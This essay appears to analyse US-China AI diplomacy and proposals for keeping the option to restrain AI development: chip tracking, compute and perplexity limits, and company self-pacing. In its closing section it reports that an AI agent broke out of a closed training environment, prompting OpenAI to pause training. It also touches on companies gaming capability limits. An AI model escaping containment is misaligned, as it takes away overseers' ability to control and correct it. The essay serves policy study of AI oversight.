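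The talks have also continued despite some provocation. Two weeks before the September summit, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. On 16 November, the day after the United States and nine other countries signed their declaration in San Francisco, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, as 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported. Three days later Xi met Trump as planned. Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. So far it seems to consist of talks in which neither side has given up very much.

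Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could end it. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, although BigGo Finance reports that both sides agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. The arrangement also depends a good deal on the two presidents personally. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029.

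## Keeping the option to restrain AI development

The United States and China have promised each other very little so far. A serious enough accident could make both want real limits on AI, but by then it might be too late to impose them. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett looks for the events that would make it too late. Governments still have the means to restrain AI development because a few factories produce virtually all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett also assumes that today's models are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

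### A limit that governments could enforce

Whether governments could still restrain AI depends on the restrictions, so the paper assumes a particular set based on an international agreement that Barnett and three colleagues proposed in 2025.

States would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of compute. Owners would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices would check that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. Governments would track new chips from the factory to ensure that the chips went only to those data centres. They would also restrict research that weakened the limit, such as work on training equally capable models with less compute. Each state would let the others verify its compliance. People could go on using existing models, which would limit what they gave up.

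The regime concentrates on training because training is much easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trained parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters of chips.

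Slowing AI or steering it towards safer methods would need much the same monitoring as a halt. Laws that rely on liability or on companies' own safety reports need less monitoring, but they give other countries less assurance.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
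|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeat of the monitoring devices |
| Training limits | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Their development; their release; release of models that can run without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

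Most of the political obstacles are reversible. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. So the reluctance of Trump and Xi to accept limits does not by itself end the chance to restrain AI development. It matters because the technology keeps advancing in the meantime, and nobody can unlearn a better training method.

Barnett also describes how these developments cause one another. Eight of the other 14 can lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, so this is the event governments most need to prevent.

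Existing models may already meet Barnett's definition, which covers models that could substantially help people build directly harmful ones, including by automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Barnett gives no figure for what counts as substantial help. If a doubling is enough, governments already have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which is harder than controlling training alone.

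### What happens to a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls *r*-fold each year, an *F*-fold fall takes 12 × ln *F* / ln *r* months. Barnett cites estimates of *r* ranging from 3 to 60.

| Fall in the compute needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 25 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 13 months |
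| 1,000-fold | 75 months | 20 months |

If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as the law allows, developers could legally train it after 25 months at the slower rate, or after only seven at the faster rate. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then forbid more harmless work and have to find ever smaller clusters. The compute needed would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in 20 months at the faster rate, so a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take 100.

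The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The 60-fold figure applies when a developer reproduces an ability that someone else's model already has. Such a developer can learn from published work and from the stronger model's outputs. A limit that prevented the stronger model from being built would remove some of this help, so the rate for new abilities may be nearer the lower figure. However, AI's growing role in research tends to raise the rate.

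Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. They could, for example, track the fairly small number of people who can advance frontier AI and interview them regularly about their work. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Acting before the danger is visible

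Barnett admits that there are no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because the warning they are waiting for may come too late.

The case for acting early depends on what it would cost. Suppose the option to restrain AI development has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing each year, early measures would halve that chance, and governments have a 20 per cent chance of one day needing the option. A year of those measures is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one per cent, of the harm that governments could not prevent without the option. If the harm equalled a year of world output, which is more than $100 trillion, the measures would be worth at least $1 trillion a year. These probabilities are invented, but a register of chips would cost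 far less than $1 trillion a year, so it would do little damage if it proved unnecessary.

A ban on frontier training would be a far more harmful mistake. Companies are building data centres because they expect better models, and patients would wait longer for any medicines those models might have helped to discover. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

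On the same figures, an invisible threshold does not create a deadline. With a 10 per cent risk of losing the option each year, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years of inaction. The case for acting would be just as good next year, provided the option still existed. But this also means that the option's survival for another year could never prove the warning wrong. Ding joked in ChinAI that Anthropic's next annual paper would announce a limited window before 2030. Officials who hear such warnings every year may stop listening, which is another harm a false alarm can do.

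Barnett's five recommendations stop well short of a ban. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring devices, follow what AI models can do, and talk to one another, especially the United States and China. Barnett calls the costs "relatively small", which seems right for most of the recommendations. Requiring reports from developers and protecting whistleblowers would impose little burden. But Barnett also suggests limiting how many chips are sold directly to small buyers, who would rent from large data centres instead. The burden could be greater here, because many countries want their own chips so that no foreign government or company can cut them off.

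The bigger problem is that these measures do little about the developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. They don't slow the search for more efficient training methods. They also don't stop a company from training a dangerous model, although better reporting would give governments a chance to step in. Even if governments carried out all five measures and knew where the chips were, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model could keep falling.

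### What has to start early and what can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) offers a way to decide which preparations are urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If so, some problems can wait until much more capable AI can help. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value today if AI will soon do it far faster.

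Other work has to start early because people and institutions will not speed up with the technology. If history had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people who will make the decisions may already be in their jobs.

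Early rules can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the Outer Space Treaty, which has lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any change, and hope that norms on autonomous weapons might last too. But a limit on AI would be harder to obey than the space treaty has been. For most of those years few countries could do much in space, so they rarely had to give up much to comply, whereas a limit on AI would forbid something that companies and armies badly want.

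The most interesting opportunity they describe exists only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share, and it would have little reason to keep an earlier promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, so the agreement would need a means of enforcement that the winner could not disable.

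MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce better ways to enforce treaties, and ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. Governments might therefore be able to make agreements in the 2030s that they cannot make now. This is the best reason to doubt that the window for restraint only narrows. But an AI system capable of designing such tools might also be able to automate AI research, and Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone from building a system that can do so.

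### How a lead gets in the way

A large American lead would spoil the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because it would remove much of the uncertainty about who will win. If Washington put its chances of winning at 50 per cent, it might gladly accept a guaranteed half. If tighter chip controls raised that estimate to 90 per cent, it would want far more, and Beijing would have to give up most of what it hoped for.

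Keeping the option to restrain AI development and maintaining a lead in it require some of the same policies. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment because they keep chip production in a few factories, and stricter enforcement against smuggling because smuggled chips leave no records. Anthropic wants both policies in order to maintain the lead. A government could adopt them now without deciding which aim it preferred.

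They differ on what Beijing has to agree to. Ding argues in a footnote that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if verification depends on devices inside the chips. He allows that the controls might still be justified, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback. Barnett's version of such a device would disable a chip that couldn't securely report its location. Chinese officials are already wary of such devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a back door.

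If Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips instead, Washington will need Huawei to build in the monitoring and will have to trust that it works. The two governments could design and test a device together, so that neither had to take the other's word, but this would require the kind of technical cooperation that chip controls discourage. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. They did so although neither depended on the other for its weapons.

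MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, because they fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. Barnett, however, wants them concentrated so that inspectors can count them. A few large data centres in each of several democracies might satisfy both, although every additional country would make a worldwide agreement harder to negotiate.

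Anthropic has argued for both a lead and restraint. On 4 June 2026, three weeks after its paper on securing a lead, it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary. They stopped short of calling for a pause, The Decoder noted, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

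### Limiting ability instead of compute

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of a different kind, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

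Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss because it describes a model after the first and largest stage of training.

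A limit on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a limit on compute. It applies to the result of training, so governments would not have to tighten it whenever somebody found a more efficient method. But it is much harder to check from outside. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they need access to the model to measure its perplexity.

Companies could also reach any given limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its latest model's loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old pace.

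Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. He said that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could game it. A perplexity limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which he said has safety problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as an example of what perplexity misses. The two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

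Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability grew about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so two years of progress would take nearly four. That would be worth having, but it would not stop anyone from eventually building a dangerous model.

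Much the same applies to an objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The objection is that companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not use while a limit was in force, and could catch up quickly when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance and, ideally, that companies also limit their research on pretraining. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

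OpenAI and Anthropic have both already slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI says, as Constantin reports, that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had broken out of a closed training environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At the latest pace METR has measured, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks and nine per cent in 14 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it.

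So far, neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company has a part in the plan. If American companies adopted a limit that halved their pace, as in Ivanov's estimate, while Chinese companies carried on as before, the eight-month American lead would disappear in about 17 months. The lead might last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. To keep the limit beyond that point without falling behind, the United States would need China to accept it too. Each country would also have to let outsiders measure its companies' unreleased models, which neither government has offered to do.
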